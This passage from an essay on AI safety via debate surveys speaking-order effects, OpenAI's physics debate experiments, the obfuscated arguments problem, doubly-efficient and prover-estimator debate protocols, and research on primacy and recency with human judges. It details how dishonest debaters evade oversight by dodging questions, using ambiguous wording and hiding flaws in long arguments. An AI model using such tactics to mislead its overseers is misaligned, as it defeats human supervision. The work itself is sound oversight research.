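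Christiano's advice also favours modest answers when little time remains. If a claim rests on two statements that merely look plausible, "I don't know, but I suspect so" is a better answer than "definitely yes", and a debater who gives it should beat one who overstates the same evidence. This also makes circular arguments less appealing, since the judge's uncertainty about the last statement carries back to the claim it supports.

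Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption would often be false early in training, when debaters still miss good objections. Even later, an unanswered argument shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from challenging it. His reply therefore fixes the odd-even problem in principle, but the judge must still decide how much to trust an unanswered speech that comes before the last one. The reply also relies on the judge's unaided guess about the last speech, so a judge with a strong recency bias could follow the instructions sincerely and still favour the last speaker.

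Demski also worried that debaters who know when the debate will end could save an indefensible statement for the last speech, or use one in the speech before that if the opponent would need more than one reply to expose it. He suggested ending debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every speech, so that a speaker would always risk an answer. But once the debate has stopped, this gives the judge no more information about the last speech, because the opponent still had no chance to answer it.

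### What OpenAI told its judges about concessions

Christiano's team at OpenAI had already been testing rules of this kind. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics questions in the second half of 2019. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters often avoided questions or steered attention away from the weak parts of their case, so the researchers introduced a more rigid structure. Because they were also concerned about the advantages of going first or last, they had both debaters write their arguments at the same time and then object to each other's.

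A debater could challenge an objection or concede it, in which case it became part of his argument. The next round addressed one challenged objection, and whoever won that round won the whole debate. Each new round reduced the remaining depth by one.

If the debaters conceded every objection before reaching the depth limit, the judge ruled on the arguments in front of him. Barnes and colleagues told him to assume that he would more likely than not have accepted each conceded objection after a debate, and that there were no other obvious objections he would probably have accepted. They gave him these instructions only if some depth remained. This follows the same principle as Christiano's reply to Demski, since the judge learns from a concession only when the debater could have contested the objection.

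The researchers wrote that they were "pretty sure" the instructions were wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning benefits from making any objection with a better than 10% chance of success. The honest debater should challenge the objection only if he is more likely to win that dispute than to win after conceding.

Suppose the judge would accept the objection after a debate only 15% of the time. The honest debater then has an 85% chance of winning if he challenges it. If conceding it leaves him with an 88% chance, he should concede. The judge then assumes that a debate would probably have led him to accept the objection, when it would probably have led him to reject it.

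The assumption about objections nobody made has a similar flaw. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning shouldn't make an objection with an 80% chance of success, because the opponent could challenge it and lower the honest debater's chance of winning. Yet under the instructions, the judge would assume that no obvious objection of this strength exists. A debater's silence is therefore weaker evidence that there is no such objection when the debater is well ahead than when they are losing and need a successful objection.

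Better instructions are difficult to write because the judge's inferences affect the debaters' choices. If the judge gives less weight to conceded objections, conceding does less damage to a debater's case, so debaters concede more often and the judge learns less from each concession. Barnes and colleagues recognised this circularity but had no solution.

They also asked the judge to assume that one debater was completely honest. He could then accept any claim both debaters agreed on, and treat clear evidence of a lie as decisive. Both debaters might lie in training, but the researchers argued that honesty would still be the best strategy as long as it beat every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They were less confident that the assumption would help dishonest debaters improve gradually, because the judge might not reliably reward the less dishonest of two liars.

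Letting debaters extend the debate can make silence more informative. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a debate researcher describes a scheme in which a debater can give up part of his reward for another round. If both debaters want the extra round, a random draw decides who is charged. Suppose the fee is 5% of the reward for winning. A debater should then request another round if it would raise his chance of winning by more than five percentage points. If he lets the debate end, the judge learns that he expected a smaller benefit, which the judge could not learn from silence after a fixed deadline.

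### When a reply admits something

A debater's choice of reply can also be informative. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied this with a small mathematical model. Each of five equally important facts supports one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three supporting facts is right. Both debaters know all five facts, but the judge has time to hear only two. Debaters may reveal only facts that support their own side, and they cannot lie.

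Glazer and Rubinstein counted how many of the 32 possible combinations of facts would lead the judge to the wrong answer under different rules. They counted a coin toss between right and wrong as half a mistake. They assumed that the judge fixes his rule in advance and that the debaters play as well as possible.

The odd-even result also appears in a debate of two speeches. If any reply defeats the first speaker's fact, the second speaker wins whenever he has even one fact on his side. The judge then makes 15 mistakes, one fewer than the 16 he would expect from guessing.

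The judge could do much better by hearing just one debater. If he rules for the debater on any two supporting facts, he makes ten mistakes, one for each case where exactly two facts support the debater. A more careful judge puts facts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and facts 4 and 5 in another, and requires two supporting facts from the same group. A debater with three supporting facts can always provide them. A debater with only two can do so in four of the ten cases, so the judge makes four mistakes.

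The best rule for a debate in turns makes only three. The second speaker has to choose his reply according to what the first speaker said:

| First speaker's fact | Replies that win for the second speaker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose all the facts are equally important, and the first speaker reveals fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3. If fact 2 supported the second speaker, he would have won by revealing it, so the judge can infer that it doesn't. The judge effectively has two facts in the first speaker's favour and one in the second's, rather than a tie.

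The order in which the same two facts are presented can change who wins. The second speaker loses whether he answers fact 1 with fact 3 or fact 3 with fact 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has at least one pair of facts like this. There are ten possible pairs, but an optimal rule can allow at most eight winning replies, so in some pairs neither fact defeats the other.

People seem to make similar inferences in ordinary disputes. The economists asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent has just shown that it has got worse in Bangkok, and the student can answer with evidence about Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. Another 62 students were given the same problem with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok,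 and 78% of them chose Brussels.

Geography was irrelevant to the claim about most capitals, but an opponent who skips the obvious comparison may seem to be hiding something. In a separate question about television schedules, 69% of 58 students preferred to answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday rather than one about Thursday. These surveys are small, and Glazer and Rubinstein presented them as support for an intuition that needed more testing.

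### Whether removing the last word helps

In the model's version of simultaneous debate, each debater has to choose one fact without seeing the other's choice, and the best rule leads to five mistakes. That is more than under the best rule for debate in turns, or even the best rule for hearing a single speaker.

One of the best simultaneous rules arranges the five facts in a circle, so that fact 5 is next to fact 1. The second debater wins only if he reveals a fact next to the one the first debater reveals. Suppose the first debater has facts 1 and 2, while the second has facts 3, 4 and 5 and is therefore right. The second debater needs to reveal fact 5 if the first reveals fact 1, and fact 3 if the first reveals fact 2. Since he can't see the first debater's choice, he has to guess, and wins only half the time.

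A debater who spoke second would always choose the right fact to answer with, but he would also win some debates that he should lose. If the first debater has facts 1, 2 and 4, the second can use fact 3 or fact 5 to answer whichever fact the first reveals. Under this rule, speaking in turns produces five mistakes, the same number as speaking simultaneously, but all of them favour the last speaker. Making the debate simultaneous removes the order effect without making the judge more accurate.

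| Format and rule | Mistakes out of 32 | Judge accuracy | Last speaker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turns, any reply wins | 15 | 53% | 97% |
| In turns, a neighbouring fact wins | 5 | 84% | 66% |
| Simultaneous, a neighbouring fact wins | 5 | 84% | No last speaker |
| One speaker, best rule | 4 | 88% | No opponent |
| In turns, best rule | 3 | 91% | 47% |

The percentages assume that all 32 combinations are equally likely. Under the best rule for speaking in turns, the last speaker wins slightly less than half the time, so a good judge can use the last reply without favouring the person who gives it. Removing the last word helps when the judge would otherwise give it too much weight, but it also removes the information in the choice of reply.

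However, the best rule may be too complicated for people to use. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a judge who can distinguish only between cities in the Far East and other cities. The best rule he can use for a debate in turns requires the second speaker to answer with another city from the same group as the first speaker's. With this rule, he makes seven mistakes. If he instead hears only one speaker and requires two cities from the same group, he makes four. In this model, a reply is valuable if the judge knows what to infer from it, but otherwise it can be worse than no reply.

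The model also excludes lying and allows each side only one fact. It can't show that an AI debate in turns would beat a simultaneous one, and the economists didn't intend it as a general theory. But it is a counterexample to the idea that removing the last word must make the judge more accurate.

### A rational judge who knows the order

So far, the judge has committed himself to a rule before the debate. Glazer and Rubinstein also consider a judge who hears both speeches and then chooses the answer he thinks is more likely to be correct. He knows who spoke first and understands the debaters' strategies. He can still limit his mistakes to three, the fewest possible, because the rule in the table is a sensible way to interpret what he hears given those strategies.

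Suppose the first speaker reveals fact 1. In this equilibrium, the second speaker reveals fact 2 if he can. If he reveals fact 3 instead, the judge infers that fact 2 also supports the first speaker, but doesn't know which side facts 4 and 5 support. The first speaker is right unless both of those support his opponent, so the judge gives him a 75% chance of being right. If the second speaker reveals fact 2, the first speaker's chance falls to 20%. It is below half because the first speaker would have started with a fact his opponent couldn't answer, if he had one.

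But the same rational judge can also make seven mistakes if the debaters follow a different convention. In an equilibrium that the economists call particularly natural, the first speaker reveals the lowest-numbered fact in his favour. The second speaker replies with the next fact in his own favour, or with his lowest-numbered one if he has none later. The judge assumes that the facts each speaker skipped supported the other side. He then counts the facts he has heard or inferred, and chooses the first speaker in a tie.

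For example, if the first speaker reveals fact 1 and the second reveals fact 2, the count is one each and the first speaker wins. Facts 3, 4 and 5 could all support the second speaker, but the judge has no way to know. Under this convention the judge is right about 78% of the time, and the last speaker wins only 34% of debates. So even when the judge knows the order and everyone is rational, the judge can still favour one speaking position, in this case the first.

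Changing what debaters may say can remove the mistakes entirely, even if the second speaker always has the last word. In another version, the first speaker names three facts that he claims support his side, without proving any of them. The second speaker wins if he can show that one of the three supports him instead. If the first speaker is right, he has three true facts to name, and the second speaker can't refute any of them. If he is wrong, he has at most two, so any list of three contains a false claim that the second speaker can refute.

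Glazer and Rubinstein connect this to work by Lipman and Seppi, who studied debaters who could make false claims and refute each other with evidence. Lipman and Seppi found that a judge can sometimes reasonably believe one side unless the other refutes it, even if the debaters can prove very little. In the three-fact debate, the second speaker's silence is conclusive because that speaker knows which claim is false, has time to say so, and can prove it.

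## Arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot find in time

In the three-fact debate, the second speaker can refute a false list because he knows which fact is false. If he knows only that one of the three must be false, he has to pick one at random, and he exposes the lie only a third of the time, even though he has the last word and enough time to use it. The proof by Irving and colleagues that debate can settle any question in PSPACE avoids this problem by assuming that debaters can always find the false step. OpenAI's researchers encountered this problem when they tried debate with human experts.

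### Debates about physics problems

Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. An honest expert defended the correct answer and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

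The researchers had first planned a less demanding test. They would show transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had read a single explanation or none. The workers tended to rush. The researchers then tried smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. They set the 90% target because they wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't have shown.

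In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided the question by pretending not to understand what "varying" meant, then asked a question of his own. Honest debaters could always reply, but they had no way to make their opponents answer. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down into claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. If such a case was compelling, the honest debater spent the debate attacking it and never presented his own.

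The structured format from the previous section, which narrows the debate to one disputed objection at a time, made it harder to change the subject. It also exposed a problem with how claims were worded.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Debaters in the structured format had 250 characters per argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. A dishonest debater could therefore make a vague claim and decide later what it meant. In one debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

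"The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, or only the ice. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but the water doesn't spill over because the total displacement stays the same. The dishonest debater said he meant only the ice when the honest debater disputed the increase, and the ice and the air together when the honest debater disputed the spilling. Explaining this trick to a judge in a few words was difficult and didn't work reliably.

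The remedy was cross-examination, which here means questioning an earlier copy of the opponent. It is unrelated to the single-objection format of the same name in the second section. The copy has only the information the debater had when he made the statement, so its answer can't depend on what happened later in the debate. The honest debater can ask a question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

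In the iceberg debate, he asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice and air or only to the ice. If the copy says only the ice, he attacks the step from higher displacement to spilling water. If it says both, he attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and doesn't sink. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. If a copy refuses to choose, he can quote the refusal, which the researchers hoped would make his opponent look evasive.

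Cross-examination involves questioning a copy of a debater from earlier in the debate, which is possible with an AI model but not with a human. One substitute was to bring in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Another was to replay the debate from the disputed statement whenever an answer surprised the other side, which requires some good faith from the debaters. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples, but they expected it to cause trouble in training because a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent's copy of the same model while staying consistent with its own copies. They compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they make the same move.

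### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination can establish what a claim means, but the honest debater still has to know which claim is false. Elizabeth Barnes had trouble with this when she played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could still use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

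Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both debaters know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its prime factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater picks some number *X* and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number.

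The honest debater can present the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest one then replies that the proof must contain a mistake, though he can't say where, which is the same complaint the honest debater makes about his argument. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would succeed, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that checking the test is much easier than factoring the number. They were more worried about arguments where the two cases look alike.

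A debater can use formal logic to construct an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find in time. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false (the second if *A* is true, the first if *A* is false), but nobody in the debate knows which. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way by picking another uncertain statement, which doubles the number of assertions without adding another false one. After 20 rounds, there are about a million assertions, one of which is false.

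The same thing can happen in an argument with many errors. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about how many numbers in a very large range have some property. The debaters can count short ranges exactly but can only estimate long ones. Suppose the defender's total is 1,024 too high, and he uses the estimates to divide the excess evenly between the two halves. Both halves are then 512 too high, so the attacker is right whichever half he challenges. If we ignore the noise in the estimates, the attacker is also right in each of the next nine challenges, but the excess halves each time, until the defender's count is too high by one.

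He can't divide an error of one, so from then on only one half is wrong at each step, and the attacker's estimate is too rough to tell which. He has to guess, and each guess halves his chance of ending on the error. In general, if the defender starts with *k* errors and the debate takes *n* challenges to reach a range that somebody can count, the attacker catches him with probability of about

*k* / 2^*n*, once *n* exceeds log₂(*k*).

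With 1,024 errors, log₂(*k*) is 10. The attacker almost always succeeds in a debate with ten challenges, but only 25% of the time with twelve, 3% with fifteen and 0.1% with twenty. More rounds therefore help the liar here, whereas they helped the honest side in the list debate because the attacker could do the sums himself.

No speaking order can solve this problem. If the judge accepts any argument that survives its challenges, the defender wins almost every debate, honest or not, while the attacker wins almost every debate if the judge accepts the complaint that there must be a flaw somewhere. Under either rule the judge is guessing, as in the list debate that ended a round too soon, but here another speech doesn't help because neither side has anything new to say. Christiano's advice about silence also fails, because an unchallenged statement with many rounds remaining is good evidence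 only if the opponent would have recognised a false one.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments didn't look very different from these. When they started to write out two of the obfuscated arguments in full, each had around 30 statements before it was half finished. In one, the final statement the debaters disagreed about most was given a probability of nearly 100% by the honest debater and 96% by the dishonest one. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

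Experts are vulnerable to arguments whose flaw they can't find in time because they often know something for reasons they can't explain briefly. A physicist may distrust a way of setting up a problem because similar approaches have gone badly before, but a layperson can't check that experience step by step.

The evidence is limited because the researchers built the arguments themselves. When a reader asked in the comments whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The researchers were also less sure that the tactic mattered in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has easier ways to cause confusion. But they had no fix for it, and concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make the conclusion wrong. The two main replies to the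 problem correspond roughly to these two kinds of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. A round resembles the single-objection format in the second section. The defender writes out every step of his argument in enough detail for a person to judge any single step. The attacker then names a step he says is wrong, and the judge decides the debate by checking that step.

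The defender has written out the whole argument, so he can't hide an error in a part he has yet to write. The attacker doesn't need to guess where an error is, because he can check every step himself using about as much computing power as the defender used to write the argument. If all the steps are correct, speaking last doesn't help the attacker, since any step he names will pass.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, "doubly-efficient" refers to two limits on effort. The honest side should need little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, and the number of human judgments shouldn't grow with the size of the problem. A person supervising a model that drafts contracts would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was. The researchers extended the result to human judgments that vary at random, and formalised the main theorem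 for that case in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The method depends on the full argument being short enough to write. A dishonest debater couldn't argue that RSA-2048 has no factors by ruling them out one by one, because the argument would need far more lines than any computer could produce. But many honest arguments would also be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may quickly reach an answer by reasoning that people can't judge, while the argument they could judge is too long for it to write. In software, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of a program works, including the pieces nobody doubts.

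If the honest attacker needs this little computation, the debate may not need a second debater. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be converted into a single-prover argument with the same guarantees. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops such single-prover protocols for computations that rely on an outside source of answers, such as human judgment. With only one side arguing, there is no last-speaker advantage, but the checker has to ask the questions.

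### Estimating where the error might be

The other reply keeps the short debate and changes what the attacker has to do. In an ordinary debate, admitting uncertainty puts an honest debater at a disadvantage. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an event with a 98% chance of happening, which the honest debater puts at 98% and the dishonest one at 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They proposed scoring the debaters' probabilities so that accurate ones score highest on average.

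*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a protocol based on probability estimates. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and divides her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, without locating a flaw, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Each round then has five steps:

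1. Alice says whether Bob's current estimate is too high, too low or about right.
2. She lists subclaims that would settle the current claim.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the current claim with Bob's earlier estimate. If they differ and Alice predicted the direction, she gains points from Bob in proportion to the difference. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
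5. She chooses one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the estimate under dispute.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the comparison in step 4.

Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs a quick primality test and puts the probability that it is prime at zero. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob doesn't know which range contains one, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. Together, these estimates imply that the number isn't prime, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit.

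She now picks a range and says that 90% is too low. If a human could check that range immediately, she would gain 0.1 points nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. Splitting the range again doesn't help her, because Bob can give each of the ten smaller ranges 99% and remain consistent. She could beat his estimates only by knowing where the factor is. If she can work that out, Bob has enough computing power, in theory, to work it out too.

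When neither side can find the flaw, Alice can't gain by hiding it, whereas in the earlier protocols the defender could win because neither side could find it.

### Why the honest prover needs a robust argument

Bob could also use small doubts dishonestly. Suppose a claim is true but depends on ten subclaims all being true. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, which implies that the whole claim is certainly false. Alice knows that every subclaim is true, but Bob is off by only ten percentage points on each. He can split each error the same way in later rounds, until the errors are so small that she has almost nothing to expose.

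The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the subclaims' probabilities change a little. The number ρ measures this stability. If no subclaim's probability is off by more than ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion must be at most ρε. ρ is 10 for the claim that depends on all ten subclaims, and 4 for the earlier claim about a majority of published papers, if two thirds of them do support it. To make the claim about papers look certainly false, Bob would have to be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some paper, and Alice could choose that one.

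The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for whatever Alice lost earlier. With *d* rounds before the final check, an honest Alice who has a stable argument that she fully understands earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 60% of the time would earn about 60% as much as an honest one, so she does best by telling the truth.

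Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, an attacker who chose subclaims at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ = 4, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 debates to produce a useful difference in reward. For the argument where all ten subclaims must hold, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the method needs about as many debates as random choice.

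An honest prover whose only arguments are fragile will lose, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish her from a liar. Rejecting both is safer than accepting both, but it makes debate less useful. The protocol's designers suggest that a proof-checking program might handle mathematical proofs, where every step matters, while debate handles questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

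The theorem has other limits. It applies on average over a set of questions, not to each one. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. More importantly, the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has during training. An earlier version of the paper also had an error in the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

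Li and colleagues, who include four of the same researchers, removed some of these limits later in 2026. In their protocol, applied to published papers in the second section, Bob can pick a subclaim at random, with suitable probabilities, and continue the debate on it. He can instead show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. The guarantee covers every individual question, and Bob no longer needs a strategy tailored to a particular Alice.

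The number of repetitions needed still depends on stability. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie in a single debate, so about 4,700 repetitions would be enough to make him 99% sure of catching it. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without knowing how the verdicts on different questions are related. Handling fragile arguments would therefore require a further assumption about how people judge.

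### A test with trained models

These theorems don't show that ordinary training would produce an honest Alice or a well-calibrated Bob. Guan and Hou (2026) investigated this in *When Debate Fails* by training language models to play a prover-estimator game on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover had to break the claim that a particular answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator gave a probability for each one. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and decided the final claims by majority vote over several checks.

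The prover and estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. Each iteration updated the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Only every fifth iteration updated the prover, so that the estimator could adapt to it first, as recommended in the theory.

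Neither model clearly learned its role. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without lasting improvement, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model remained almost flat. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

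A transcript from the three-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it had access to the passage. If the subclaims aren't relevant to the question, even a perfect verdict on the last one does little to help answer it.

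Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to small scale. Their experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the models were far weaker than the systems debate is meant to supervise. Guan and Hou themselves list model size and computing power among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator directly on the larger models' verdicts, instead of on the rewards in the original protocol.

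The theorem assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims and has a stable way to combine them. This prover met neither condition, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. The experiment does show that setting up the rewards and running standard training may not produce a prover that meets them, at least with small models. It doesn't settle whether the protocol stops obfuscated arguments, because the debates were shallow and Guan and Hou didn't include any deliberately hidden flaws. They recommend first making the final verdicts reliable, then training the estimator separately until it is well calibrated, and testing against hidden flaws only after joint training is stable.

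## Speaking order with human judges: laboratories, courts and debating tournaments

Human judges may give a speech more weight simply because of when they hear it. Psychologists have studied this effect for a century without finding a consistent rule. In 1925, Frederick Lund gave college students two documents on opposite sides of a controversial issue, and the one they read first influenced them more, whichever side it took. A study published in 1950 found the opposite. Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale then took up the question. The encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* reports that many studies in this research found an advantage for the first message, others found one for the last, and some found neither.

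### How delays change the effect

Miller and Campbell (1959) found one reason for the disagreement. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes how they edited the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporizer so that all the plaintiff's material formed one block and all the defendant's formed a second. They then varied the delay between the two blocks and the delay between the second block and the verdict, setting each to either zero or a week.

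| | Verdict straight away | Verdict a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Second case follows the first immediately | No clear order effect | Primacy |
| Second case follows a week later | Recency | No clear order effect |

Forgetting explains most of this pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a person retains 30% of a case after one week and 25% after two. If he hears the cases a week apart and decides immediately after the second, he weighs 30% of the first against all of the second. If he hears both together and decides a week later, he retains 30% of each, so any advantage from making the first impression can show. If he hears them a week apart and decides a week after the second, he retains 25% of the first and 30% of the second, which is nearly even.

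Lawson (1968) reviewed such experiments in *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* to see whether courtrooms meet the conditions for an order effect, and stressed that primacy occurs only under certain conditions. Recency seems more likely in a long trial, since jurors may hear the first evidence days before the last but retire soon after the closing speeches. A debate that a judge reads in an hour is closer to the top left of the table, where Miller and Campbell found no clear effect.

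### How much better the first speaker has to be

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) proposed a formula for order effects, called the belief-adjustment model. The judge's belief in a claim, *S*, lies between 0 and 1, and he revises it after each speech:

after support of strength *p*: new *S* = *S* + (1 − *S*)*p*

after an attack of strength *q*: new *S* = *S* − *Sq*

Both strengths run from 0 to 1. Support closes a fraction *p* of the gap between the judge's belief and certainty, while an attack removes a fraction *q* of his current belief. An attack therefore lowers belief more when belief is high. The full model has two more constants for the judge's sensitivity to support and to attacks, and the equations here set both to 1.

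Suppose the judge's belief starts at 0.5 and each side's case has a strength of 0.5. If the supporter speaks first, the belief rises to 0.75, and the attack then halves it to 0.375. If the attacker speaks first, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The last speaker wins either way, although the two cases are equally strong.

Speaking order would not matter to a judge who followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, and gave each speech the same effect on the odds wherever it came. A speech that would raise his belief from 0.5 to 0.75 multiplies the odds by three, and one that would lower it from 0.5 to 0.25 divides them by three, so he would finish at 0.5 in either order.

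In general, support followed by an attack leaves a belief of

0.5(1 + *p*)(1 − *q*).

This is above 0.5 only if *p* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*), so the first speaker's case has to be more than 1/(1 − *q*) times as strong as the reply:

| Strength of the reply | Strength the first speaker needs to exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.00, so he cannot win |

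Better arguments can thus overcome the advantage of speaking last if the reply is weak, but not if the reply removes half or more of the judge's belief. However, the model measures an argument's strength by the judge's impression of it, not by whether it is true, so a false reply that sounds strong counts as strong.

The difference between the final beliefs in the two orders is *pq*, so recency should grow as the opposing speeches get stronger. Two arguments for the same side should produce no order effect, because each closes a fraction of the remaining gap, and the gap left after both is the same in either order. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found recency when the evidence conflicted, with larger effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value. Recency persisted even after the experimenters trained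 people to understand the task.

In this model, extra rounds of equally strong speeches don't help the first speaker. If both sides keep making speeches of strength 0.5, the belief settles at one third when the attacker speaks last and at two thirds when the supporter does. With unequal strengths, the first speaker still needs *p* to exceed *q*/(1 − *q*), regardless of the number of rounds.

Dividing the same case into smaller pieces does reduce the last speaker's advantage. Five attacks of strength 0.13 in a row do about as much damage as one of strength 0.5. If the two sides alternate such pieces for five rounds, the belief ends at about 0.47 instead of 0.375. The first speaker can then win with speeches about 15% stronger than the replies, whereas he could not win at all when each side made its whole case in one speech.

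These equations describe a judge who revises his belief as he goes. If he instead waits until the end, and the evidence is short and simple, Hogarth and Einhorn expected primacy, because he starts from the first item and adjusts for the rest. With complicated evidence, they expected him to revise his belief after each item anyway. Kerstholt and Jackson's (1998) study of legal decisions partly fits this. Participants who estimated the probability of guilt after each new piece of evidence showed recency in every case, while those who gave one estimate at the end showed it only if they had received background information.

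Irving and colleagues proposed asking the judge for an opinion after each statement, to see whether the last word was swaying him. Kerstholt and Jackson's experiment suggests that asking could itself cause some of this effect. A supervisor could check this by asking only half of the judges for running opinions and comparing their final verdicts with those of the other half.

### Mock jurors

Many later experiments used invented or edited criminal cases. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side went first and, separately, whether each side began with its weakest arguments or its strongest. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) reports that they found a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions. Costabile and Klein (2005) found that incriminating evidence was most likely to influence mock jurors when it came late in the trial.

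Engel and his co-authors also list experiments that found primacy. In a 1982 experiment, mock jurors were more likely to convict if the strongest witness statements came first. In a 1969 experiment, jurors read the prosecution and defence cases in either order, marked a tentative verdict after each, and then heard a forceful closing speech for the prosecution. The side they had read first had a clear advantage, even though the repeated verdicts should have encouraged recency.

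The medium may explain some of the conflict. Crimiscope, a Swiss criminology publication, discusses the psychologist Chester Insko's suggestion that seeing witnesses in person produces recency, while reading their testimony produces primacy. This is only partly right, since Costabile and Klein found recency with written material, as Weld and Roff had in 1938.

An earlier experiment by Insko, from 1962, is more relevant to debate because it varied whether a side answered the other's evidence. The second statement had an advantage when only it discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. The first had the advantage when only it dealt with the opposing evidence and jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. In these comparisons, the side that answered its opponent did better, whether it spoke first or second. The last speaker in a sequential debate gets an extra reply, so an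 experiment that only reverses the speaking order of complete debates can't separate the effect of recency from the effect of that reply.

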